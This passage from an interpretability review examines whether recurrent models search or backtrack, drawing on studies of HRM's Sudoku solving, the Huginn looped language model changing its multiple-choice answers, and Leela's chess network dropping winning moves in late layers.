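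In the time-shift test, the researchers moved the high-level state between rounds of the same puzzle. Putting a later state into an early round raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and putting an earlier state into a late round lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Rodrigues and Kang say this confirms that refinement is monotonic. But the effects are small, and the state from the last round helped slightly less than the state from six rounds earlier. The effects are also averages over 1,000 puzzles, so they do not show that every grid keeps improving.

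HRM's two levels do not seem essential. A plain recurrent transformer with a single state solved 51.4 percent of puzzles at its best, and a similar design solved 48.4 percent. A transformer that made only one pass solved at most 0.4 percent. Ge, Liao and Poggio also tested variants of the design in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), and Ren and Liu cite their work as evidence that the hierarchy contributes little. HRM's ability to solve hard Sudokus seems to depend mainly on repeating the same computation.

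In another experiment, Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle. When they did this in the fifth of the 16 rounds, the share of correct cells fell by 60.6 points, and the output moved towards the other puzzle's solution. This is good evidence that the high-level state carries the answer.

This also suggests that the network is poor at detecting when its answer doesn't fit the puzzle. HRM receives the original clues again in every round, and it had 11 rounds left to detect the mismatch. It recovered much better from an early erased state than from a state that held another puzzle's solution. We would expect this if that solution lay near a stable state that the network had difficulty leaving.

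### How sudden jumps produce smooth averages

The gradual averages and the sudden jumps are compatible. Suppose that every unsolved puzzle has e wrong cells and drops to zero when the network solves it. If u(t) is the share of puzzles still unsolved after t rounds, then

average number of wrong cells = u(t) · e.

If every unsolved puzzle has 28 wrong cells and one in ten unsolved puzzles jumps to the solution each round, the average number of wrong cells across all puzzles falls from 28.0 to 25.2, 22.7 and 20.4. This looks like steady refinement, although each puzzle always has either 28 wrong cells or none.

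HRM's results are close to this pattern. In one sample, Rodrigues and Kang counted 93 solved puzzles and 107 failures. If about the same proportion were solved in the tests that averaged 81.8 percent correct cells, the failed grids would be about 66 percent correct, with about 28 of the 81 cells wrong. The one-pass transformer made about 31 errors per puzzle. By this estimate, HRM's failed grids after 16 rounds are only a little better than a single pass could produce, and most of the average improvement comes from puzzles it solves completely.

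This calculation does not rule out gradual progress before a jump, because the internal state might approach the solution while the decoded digits stay the same. To test this, researchers have to align the runs by the round in which each puzzle was solved, instead of averaging over all puzzles at the same round.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the high-level state changes at each step in the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor to HRM that also updates two states repeatedly. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a version with five million parameters solves 87.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme. Krishna and colleagues took 1,000 particularly hard puzzles from this collection and examined those that the network solved only after its normal limit of 16 steps. The high-level state typically changed by 24 percent of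 its length in the step before the solution and by 88 percent in the solving step. In 99.3 percent of these puzzles, the solving step changed the state more than any earlier step.

Many earlier steps also changed the decoded grid, but the high-level state changed much less than in the jump. Changed digits therefore don't reliably indicate when something important happens inside the network. The jump could be the end of a slow internal process or a chance escape from a wrong answer, and we can't tell which from its size.

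### Rule violations that researchers can decode

A network that backtracks needs a way to detect contradictions. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to tell whether the digit at a cell repeats elsewhere in its row, column or box. By the last round, the probes were right for about 88 percent of cells, up from 74 percent in the first round. Some of the rise may come from solved grids, which contain no violations and so make "no violation" a better default answer.

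The probes read only the state at one cell, so that state must contain information about the digits at other cells, or at least something that correlates with it. For example, the network's uncertainty about a cell could help a probe predict a repeated digit.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers removed each probe's direction from the state, z:

z′ = z − (z · w)w,

where w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. This had no more effect than removing random directions. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4.

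These results are evidence that HRM does not rely on a simple alarm signal that the probes can detect. They do not show that HRM does not use information about conflicts, since it could store that information in several directions at once. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) reports that disrupting attention in a related recurrent transformer increased the number of rule violations per wrong cell. Attention therefore helps keep the digits consistent, at least in that network, but this does not show that the network returns to an earlier choice when digits conflict.

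By altering the Sokoban network's activations at the wall, researchers could stop it from backing out of a dead end. No one has found a comparable signal in HRM. The digits in its grids change, but neither Ren and Liu nor Rodrigues and Kang show that the network returns to an earlier choice because it has detected a contradiction.

### Stuck or still moving

Researchers disagree about what happens in failed runs. Ren and Liu describe some of them as settling at false fixed points. Rodrigues and Kang found that the state settled when the solver succeeded but kept oscillating when it failed. They present this finding as a quantitative counterpart to the false fixed points, although oscillation is closer to what Ren and Liu call trivial failure.

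The evidence from the Tiny Recursive Model is also mixed. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports that failed runs reach stable states with high error and stop exploring. But Krishna and colleagues found that the unsolved runs never settled. When they let one version of the network run for 512 steps instead of 16, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

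A false fixed point cannot fully explain a late success. HRM's update has no random component, so a state exactly at a fixed point would stay there forever, and a state converging to a stable fixed point would never escape. When HRM stays near one state for a while and then jumps to the solution, the state must be able to drift slowly away in at least one direction.

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes such places as saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. The paper covers several recurrent networks, including the Tiny Recursive Model but not HRM. Slow runs lingered near saddle points that decoded to almost correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze routes that ran into dead ends.

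In a small network trained on systems of equations, wrong answers were stable at first. Later in training, they became saddle points, and the network began to solve the problems. A network partway through this change might have some wrong answers that are stable and others that are saddle points, which could explain why some of HRM's runs escape wrong answers and others do not.

Lai and colleagues connect the saddle points with backtracking, because a solver may follow a nearly correct answer until it reaches the constraint that rules it out. They also found that the decoded answer changed more often in runs where a tiny difference in the starting state led to very different paths. This shows that the networks go through several candidate answers on difficult problems, but the state could move away from a saddle point without returning to any earlier choice.

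### Whether this is local search

Local search is a better comparison than depth-first search. A local search algorithm keeps one complete candidate, changes part of it, and generally selects changes that improve a score. To avoid getting stuck, many versions sometimes accept a worse candidate or restart from a different one. The program described earlier that moves queens around a full chessboard is a simple example.

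HRM resembles this in that it has a complete grid from the start, at least one of its false fixed points is a local minimum of a conflict count, and varied restarts help. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes the Tiny Recursive Model's computation as "adaptive search through an attractor landscape". *Equilibrium Reasoners* deliberately trains networks to have stable states that correspond to solutions, then runs them for longer and from several starting points.

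A complete grid also makes errors easier to detect. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) examines SRM, a model that fills in Sudoku cells one at a time and can never change them. On the hardest puzzles, fewer than half of its grids were still consistent with the solution after the first cell was filled, but the grids contained almost no visible violations. In a full grid, any error must break a rule or change a clue, so a method that can revise its digits has a visible error to correct.

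We still lack evidence that conflicts drive HRM's updates. Ren and Liu mapped E for one puzzle, on a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space, and did not show that each round tends to reduce E. Even if E did fall, the network might be spreading constraints from cell to cell rather than doing local search. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the high-level state at one Sudoku cell. About 37 percent of the resulting change within the high-level state stayed in the same box, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. They conclude that HRM builds wider structure from repeated local updates. This is consistent with both constraint propagation and local search.

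Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting two kinds of error in a solved state. The first would create repeated digits. The second would swap four digits, as in the table above, which changes a clue but creates no repeats. If HRM corrected the first kind much more reliably, its updates would probably depend on conflicts. If it corrected both equally well, it might be recomputing each digit from the clues.

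Whether descent on a conflict count is search depends on how the network chooses its next state. The queens program searches in the sense that it compares alternative moves, whereas a ball rolling into a valley loses height without comparing anything. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires an explicit objective, and no one has found one for conflicts in HRM.

HRM outputs a grid and an explicit estimate of whether the grid is correct, then uses that estimate to decide whether to stop or run another round. This is a simple form of generating and testing candidates. It meets the broad definition of search if the grids differ enough to count as separate candidates, but the test seems to have little influence on which candidate comes next.

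### How HRM compares with a backtracking solver

HRM assigns a digit to every cell from the first round, so it has no partial plan in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the grid encoded in the high-level state, and replacing that state with one from another puzzle changes the answer.

The network is committed to this grid in the sense that it would output the grid if stopped. But it picks the highest-scoring digit for each cell separately, so a cell can change from 4 to 7 because of a small change in two nearly equal scores. Tracking the scores would show which digits had scored well above the others before the network dropped them.

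The stopping estimate is the best candidate for a sign that HRM has detected a failure. A low estimate leads to another round, but HRM does not feed the estimate back into its state. The estimate therefore can't change the update in that round or indicate which digit to reconsider.

There is no evidence that HRM resumes from an earlier choice point. In successful runs that linger near a wrong answer, the final jump is perpendicular to the earlier movement, whereas returning to an earlier state would retrace part of the path. A stricter test would check whether the revised grid keeps the digits HRM predicted before the mistake and drops those that appeared after it.

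HRM also shows no sign of keeping a record of failed answers. A solver with such a record would avoid returning to those answers, but in many failed runs HRM's states oscillate. HRM carries only its two states from one round to the next, so if both returned to exactly the same values, the network would repeat the same sequence of grids until it ran out of rounds.

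## A looped language model that changes its answer

HRM can change dozens of digits at once, which makes its revisions hard to interpret. Revisions are easier to interpret on a four-choice question, where the model can only replace one answer with another. Cui and Ye gave such questions to Huginn, a language model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes each token, and recorded its favoured answer after every loop. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn at first gave the four options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye call such a switch backtracking and conclude that the model searches.

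### Why every loop gives an answer

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers turn the prompt into an encoding, e. A block of four layers, R, then runs repeatedly, and two final layers called the coda, C, produce probabilities for the next token. For loop i,

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})
p_i = C(s_i)

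The starting state s_0 is random, and every loop receives the input e again. Cui and Ye's equations for the model omit both details. The repeated input affects how to interpret the model's changes of answer.

In training, the number of loops varied at random around a mean of about 32, so the coda learned to read states from many different loops. If someone stops Huginn after loop 12, p_12 is its actual output, so researchers don't need to train a probe. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared readouts on arithmetic questions and found that, at the end of a loop, the coda gave sensible numbers while the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships". Cui and Ye used the coda at the end of each loop, the combination that gave sensible numbers in that comparison.

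The earliest readouts are less trustworthy. The formula that Geiping and colleagues used to set the number of loops in training gave four or fewer for only about one batch in a thousand. In their tests on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two standard sets of multiple-choice questions, Huginn scored 23 percent on both after four loops, slightly below chance, and 38 and 31 percent after 32 loops. After four loops it did much better on easy science questions, but an answer it favours early on a hard question may be little more than noise.

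These scores do show that Huginn needs its loops, unlike the fine-tuned Coconut models that answered logic questions about as well without their continuous thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) also found that both Coconut and CODI models did about as well on logic questions without continuous thoughts.

### What Cui and Ye measured

Cui and Ye wrote 260 questions covering facts, definitions, logic, arithmetic and deliberately misleading wording. Each question had three versions:

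- **Base:** the wrong options, called distractors, are plausible.
- **Easy:** the distractors have nothing to do with the question.
- **No correct answer:** another distractor replaces the right option.

They ran every version for 30 loops with the options in 25 different orders, because language models can favour an option for its position.

They counted a backtrack when one answer had the highest probability for at least three consecutive loops, and a different answer later did the same and was the final answer. The rule sets no minimum lead, so an answer could qualify with a probability of 26 percent for three loops while the other options were at about 25.

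| Base questions | Share |
|---|---|
| Cases with a backtrack | 32% |
| Abandoned answer was the distractor most similar to the question | 72% of backtracks |
| Abandoned answer was the second most similar distractor | 22% |
| Abandoned answer was the least similar distractor | 6% |
| New answer was correct | 52% |

Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a backtrack. They do not say whether this is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points, but a relative difference is much more plausible. The new answer is by definition the final one, so accuracy in these cases should be 52 percent. A gap of 34 points would put accuracy in the remaining cases at 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A relative difference would put it at 52/1.34, or about 39 percent, which is a gap of about 13 percentage points.

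### Does changing the answer help?

Cui and Ye write that the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises", but cases with a backtrack differ from cases without one in other ways. Those without one include some where Huginn favoured one wrong answer throughout and others where no answer led for long enough to count. The two groups may also contain different kinds of question.

It is better to compare the old and new answers in the same case. The shares for the three distractors add up to 100 percent, so either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer or the table leaves those cases out. If it never did, every backtrack started from a wrong answer, and a random switch to one of the other three would be right a third of the time. Huginn switched to the right answer 52 percent of the time, so the later loops contributed useful information. If the table leaves out switches away from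 correct answers, we can't tell how much of this benefit they cancelled.

Cui and Ye compare the 72 percent figure with 25 percent, but with three distractors the chance level is one in three. Even against that baseline, the figure doesn't show that Huginn is especially likely to reject superficial matches, because the most similar distractor may be the one that usually leads early. If it also led in 72 percent of the cases where a distractor led early and Huginn did not backtrack, Huginn would be no more likely to abandon it than any other distractor.

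Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, counted the harmful changes too. They compared Huginn's answers after loop 4 and loop 32 on 128 questions from each collection:

| Change from loop 4 to loop 32 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 24 | 23 |
| Correct to wrong | 7 | 27 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 30 | 51 |
| No change | 67 | 27 |

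On MMLU, Huginn's answer changes raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, it changed its answer on 101 questions and its accuracy fell slightly. When it left a wrong answer, it reached the correct one 44 percent of the time on MMLU and 31 percent on ARC-Challenge, the latter about the rate expected from switching at random. These counts don't use the three-loop rule, so they aren't directly comparable with the 32 percent, but they show that a model can change its answer often without correcting many errors.

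How often the answer changes also depends on how researchers ask for it. Luo and Yu tested the same 32 ARC-Challenge questions in two formats. When they displayed the options and scored their labels, answers after loops 8, 16 and 24 differed from the final answer 34 percent of the time. The rate was only 6 percent when they hid the options and scored the full text of each answer. The results for MMLU were similar. Cui and Ye varied the order of the options, so their design is closer to the label format, and their figure of 32 percent might be much lower with another format.

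### How one answer can overtake another

The question supplies all four candidates from the start, so Huginn does not build a partial plan and has no earlier choice point to return to. Scoring four options and picking one meets the broad definition of search, but so does answering a multiple-choice question in a single pass.

The change of answer itself may come from evidence that arrives at different speeds. Suppose that "fish" gets quick support because the word is closely associated with starfish, while support for "echinoderm" takes longer to build up. In each loop, an answer keeps part of its old score and gains some support from the repeated input:

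fish: f′ = 0.5f + 1
echinoderm: g′ = 0.8g + 0.6

Both scores start at 0. With only these two options, and probabilities proportional to e^f and e^g (where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72), the model behaves as follows:

| Loop | Score for "fish" | Score for "echinoderm" | Probability of "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 57% |
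| 4 | 1.88 | 1.77 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 48% |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2.21 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.98 | 2.37 | 40% |

"Fish" leads for four loops, then "echinoderm" leads in every later loop, so this counts as a backtrack under the three-loop rule. But neither score falls, and the probability of "fish" drops only because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Nothing detects that "fish" is wrong, and neither score depends on the other.

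This explanation also predicts that the abandoned answer will usually be the one most similar to the question, and that later answers will be better on average. The main results therefore fit overtaking about as well as they fit backtracking.

### What the three versions show

The comparison between Base and Easy is a causal experiment, because Cui and Ye kept the question and correct answer the same and changed only the distractors. They measured how long the output kept changing using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. "Exploration" ended when the divergence between consecutive loops stayed at or below 0.01 three times in a row. It took 54 percent more loops on Base questions than on Easy ones. In the abstract, they describe Easy questions as shortening exploration by 54 percent, which is not equivalent. If an Easy question takes 10 loops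 and the Base version takes 15.4, the Easy version takes 35 percent fewer loops.

So plausible distractors make Huginn's output settle more slowly, but they don't necessarily make it examine more candidates. When the options are close, the output can keep changing noticeably for longer even if the scores settle at the same speed, because the same score change has a larger effect on a probability near 50 percent. A change that moves a probability from 50 to 55 percent would move one from 95 percent to only about 96.

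When there was no correct answer, the probabilities stayed spread across the options for all 30 loops, which shows that Huginn's confidence depends on the options available. Cui and Ye describe a search that ends only when it finds something, but Huginn ran for 30 loops in every version. The probabilities would also stay spread out if the model scored the options and none scored clearly higher than the rest.

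The paper does not report how often Huginn backtracked in the Easy version. If unrelated distractors removed most of the backtracks, that would show that plausible distractors cause them, but not that Huginn detects a failure, because an unrelated distractor would also get little early support in the overtaking example.

### What Huginn carries from loop to loop

Backtracking requires an earlier failure to affect what happens next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested how much of Huginn's state lasts by replacing the encoding e partway through a run. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, starting each run with the first prompt's encoding and then switching to the second's. Huginn's final answer switched to the second prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement came after 12 of 16 loops. The old answer faded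 within about two loops, and the new one was near the top within about four.

Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continuously recomputes its answer from the input and has a memory of about two loops. This makes it less likely that the model keeps a lasting record of rejected answers, or that it accumulates evidence over many loops, as one version of the overtaking explanation holds. The scores in the example are closer to what they found, because each loop discards part of the old score and uses the input again.

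Other results also suggest that Huginn settles gradually. Geiping and colleagues found that its runs followed similar paths from different random starting states, whereas HRM's starting state could determine which fixed point it reached. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huginn's internal states quickly approached fixed points. For about 10 loops, probes got better at reading answers to easy science questions from those states, then stopped improving.

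Lu and colleagues looked for separate reasoning steps in Huginn. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked step by step should favour 6 before 7. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer usually ahead. Their order reversed around loop 6 in most examples, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer. They did not test this, so the reversal is only a possible sign of revision.

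Luo and Yu found a sign that Huginn's changes of answer are not random. They measured how much the scores of the four options changed between an intermediate loop and the last one, then reassigned those changes to the options in all 24 possible ways. On MMLU, the option leading at the intermediate loop stayed in the lead 82 percent of the time with the reassigned changes and 78 percent of the time with the real ones. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 77 and 70 percent. Huginn's later loops therefore displace the current leader more often than changes of the same size would by chance. This could be because a mechanism rejects bad answers, or because support for an early leader has stopped growing while support for its rivals has not.

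### How to tell overtaking from backtracking

Correcting a wrong answer planted in an early loop is not enough to show that a looped model backtracks. Wang and Reid planted wrong answers indirectly in Ouro, another looped language model, which repeats all 48 of its layers four times. They replaced a concept in the second loop with one that implied a different answer. When the edit failed to change the output, the planted answer typically ranked 7th after that loop but 44th by the end, while the original answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid attribute this to later loops working out the answer again from the context.

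A more informative experiment would use questions like the starfish one, where Huginn normally backtracks, and suppress its representation of the early favourite, "fish", during the first few loops. Researchers would have to repeat the edit in each of those loops, because the input would keep restoring the word. They could then track the score for "echinoderm" relative to the two remaining options. If the answers gather support independently, "echinoderm" should rise at the same point as it does without the edit. If Huginn has to reject "fish" before it evaluates "echinoderm", the timing should change.

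A change in timing could still come from direct competition between the two answers, like the competition between directions in the Sokoban network. To show backtracking, researchers would also need to find a signal that "fish" has failed. They would then need to block that signal, as Taufeeque and colleagues did at the wall, while leaving the support for "echinoderm" in place. Cui and Ye did not intervene on Huginn's internal states, and neither they nor the later studies identified such a signal.

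## A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Huginn's later loops sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and researchers do not know why. A chess network makes the same kind of mistake on thousands of puzzles, where it favours the winning move in an earlier layer but outputs a different one. Evidence suggests that this happens because the network learned to prefer safe play during training.

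### Leela without its search tree

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. Ordinary code explores possible continuations, and the network evaluates the resulting positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. The network receives a position and, in one pass through 15 transformer layers, gives every legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version playing online without search reached a rating above 2600, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

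The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. At the end, the policy head, the part that outputs moves, scores a move from square a to square b as

score(a → b) = s_a · t_b,

where s_a depends only on the activations at a, and t_b only on those at b. Anything that affects the choice of a move must therefore reach one of its two squares by the last layer.

In training, the network learned to predict how often the tree search had visited each move. It imitates the results of a search, but it could do so without searching.

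### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a much smaller network did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, a reply by the opponent and a third move that follows up on the first. A network that looks ahead should use information about the third move when it chooses the first.

To test this, they changed each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the network no longer favoured the winning move. They then patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square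 had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes on a network with random weights.

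This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, a process they say one might call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela. Considering several lines in parallel would reduce the network's need to backtrack.

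### A move preference after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they have since revised, applied the logit lens to the same network. They first had to deal with the fact that Leela normalises its activations after every attention and feed-forward step. If h is the list of activations at a square, F is one of these steps and α is a constant, the step computes

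h′ = Norm(αh + F(h)).

To decode an early layer, the researchers set F to zero in all later steps but kept the normalisation. The policy head then took the result from all 64 squares as input. They numbered the layers from 0 to 13, and the final output comes after layer 13.

As a check that the decoded preferences were meaningful, the policies from different layers played chess against each other. The policy after layer 5 was rated 993. Ratings rose slowly to 1,082 after layer 10, then much faster to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

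One might expect the network to rank the moves early and then grow more confident. The probabilities would become more concentrated while the order stayed the same. Sandmann and colleagues measured concentration by entropy, which falls as a few moves take up more of the probability. They compared each layer's ranking with the final one by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

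On 10,000 positions from computer games, the median entropy changed little across the layers. The correlation with the final ranking stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. The result was nearly the same for only the moves that had been among the top five at some layer. The network therefore reorders its preferences instead of gradually sharpening them. Since the leading move often changes in ordinary positions too, a change of leader is not by itself a sign that the network has rejected a plan.

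### A checkmate found and dropped

In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. The decoded probabilities for five of Black's moves were:

| After layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 | Rook to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
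| 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% | 13.3% |

The winning move leads from layer 0, probably because the early layers favor captures and checks in general, rather than because the network has already found the checkmate. They also favor the capture on h2, which gives check but loses the queen. The two moves separate clearly only at layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the third move. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that head's connection between the two landing squares, the winning move's final probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so some of its final support came from look-ahead.

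The last two layers then shift most of the probability to quiet moves. The network's top choice is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle when the winning first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 puzzles for difficult examples and required the network to play the later winning moves when given the first. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 difficult puzzles that the network solved.

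The look-ahead tests gave similar results on the forgotten and solved puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles, the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. By the researchers' patching test, look-ahead was present in 85.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles they could use.

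It is less certain that look-ahead produced the correct intermediate answer in each case. The researchers took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13, then cut the connection in the layer 12 head. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Cutting a similar connection in a layer 13 head as well raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 percent. Both figures are lower bounds on how often the lead depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. However, a bias toward captures and checks may have produced some of the correct answers.

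The network also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. But these ratings came from separate runs on the later positions, and don't show that the network had identified the correct move when it chose another. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gave an average winning chance of 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for solved puzzles, so neither of the network's outputs indicated the win when it chose its move.

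The network often drops the correct move very late. The correct move led in about 44 percent of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4 percent after the attention step of the last layer. The only remaining step, a feed-forward step, processes each square separately, so it cannot collect new information from elsewhere on the board. It could still react to a problem that earlier attention steps had brought to a square. The selection of puzzles exaggerates the harm this step does, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final output is wrong.

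### Steering against safe play

The network mostly drops aggressive moves. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to avoid risk, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

They measured this preference with terms from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, they calculated

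Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)], summed over all legal moves m.

If a network gives 70 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 percent to one that reduces it by 20, the average change, Δc, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. In ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on creating threats.

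The researchers then found the direction in the activations that most increased each preference, averaged over ordinary positions, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting applied this push after layer 13, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. Random directions had much less effect.

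This shows that shifting the network away from safe play usually restores the right move. It is weaker evidence that a preference for safety caused each mistake, because puzzles reward aggressive moves. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, where there was no correct leading move to restore. In total, it solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

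When the researchers pushed the activations at layer 2 instead, the intermediate preferences in the recovered puzzles stayed much the same, and about three-quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared in the last layer. The early push therefore worked mainly by weakening the late override. The researchers have not identified the weights that produce this override.

### A choice dropped without a fault

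The forgotten puzzles weaken the argument that revision is sufficient evidence of search. They show that a network can look ahead and drop its leading move without the look-ahead causing the change, since here the look-ahead supports the dropped move. This network may still search, so the puzzles do not refute the claim that revision never happens without search.

The dropped move wins, so the network did not drop it because of a real flaw. It might have miscalculated that the sacrifice failed, which would be closer to backtracking. However, one fixed adjustment, derived from ordinary positions, corrected most of the errors. A general preference explains that better than thousands of separate miscalculations, although a strong enough adjustment might also outweigh a miscalculation.

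A player can decline every sacrifice without calculating anything. Someone could argue that a preference for safety is a way of evaluating moves, and that the network therefore evaluated the winning move and rejected it. But if that counted as search, almost any choice between moves would too.

Leela's external tree search does better on the same positions because it examines what follows each move. With a budget of eight positions, it played the correct first move in 53.7 percent of forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it did so in 99.1 percent. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the version of this search that generates training data, and on average 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the training method would therefore have rewarded the move that the network drops.

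### First moves and narrow leads

The comparison with Sokoban is limited because a first move is not a partial plan. When the Sokoban network backs out of a dead end, the activations that encode the route disappear. In the chess network, researchers have shown only that the first move stops being the network's top choice. The rest of the winning line may still be present in the activations. If so, the network has overridden the plan without revising it. Comparing how well probes can read the third move just before and after the override would help show whether the line is still there.

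The first move may not have been a commitment either. In another forgotten puzzle, a winning queen sacrifice led with a probability of 57.0 percent after layer 13 but finished at 35.99 percent, just behind a pawn move at 36.12 percent. The puzzle counts as forgotten because of this 0.13 percentage point difference, though sampling from the final probabilities would select the two moves about equally often.

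The decoded preferences may also misrepresent what the earlier layers hold, because the policy head learned to read only the final activations. A trained decoder might translate the earlier activations better, but such decoders usually learn to reproduce the final output. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, this would penalise the disagreements they wanted to study. Their method avoids that problem, and the layers' playing strength shows that it recovers useful information. But it cannot show that layer 12 had settled on a move in a way that affects layer 13's computation.

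### When the override corrects a greedy capture

Late changes can also improve the move. In one puzzle that the network solved, the winning move is a bishop sacrifice on h2, but the early layers preferred to capture on e3 with a rook:

| After layer | Rook takes e3 | Bishop to h2 (wins) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.8% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 42.8% | 23.3% |
| 12 | 5.7% | 51.2% |
| Final output | 0.2% | 92.9% |

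This looks much more like a network that tries an obvious move, finds it not good enough and replaces it. But support for the sacrifice may simply have built up more slowly, as support for "echinoderm" may have in Huginn. Sandmann and colleagues did not test what caused the change.

Such corrections are common. The correct move already led after layer 13 in 76.7 percent of the 23,601 solved puzzles, and the last layer put it in front in the other 5,500 or so. The last layer also displaced a correct leading move in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. Cutting the look-ahead connections in puzzles like the bishop sacrifice would show whether look-ahead causes the corrections. If the rook capture then stayed in the lead, it would mean that the network normally replaces this greedy move because of what it finds further along the line.
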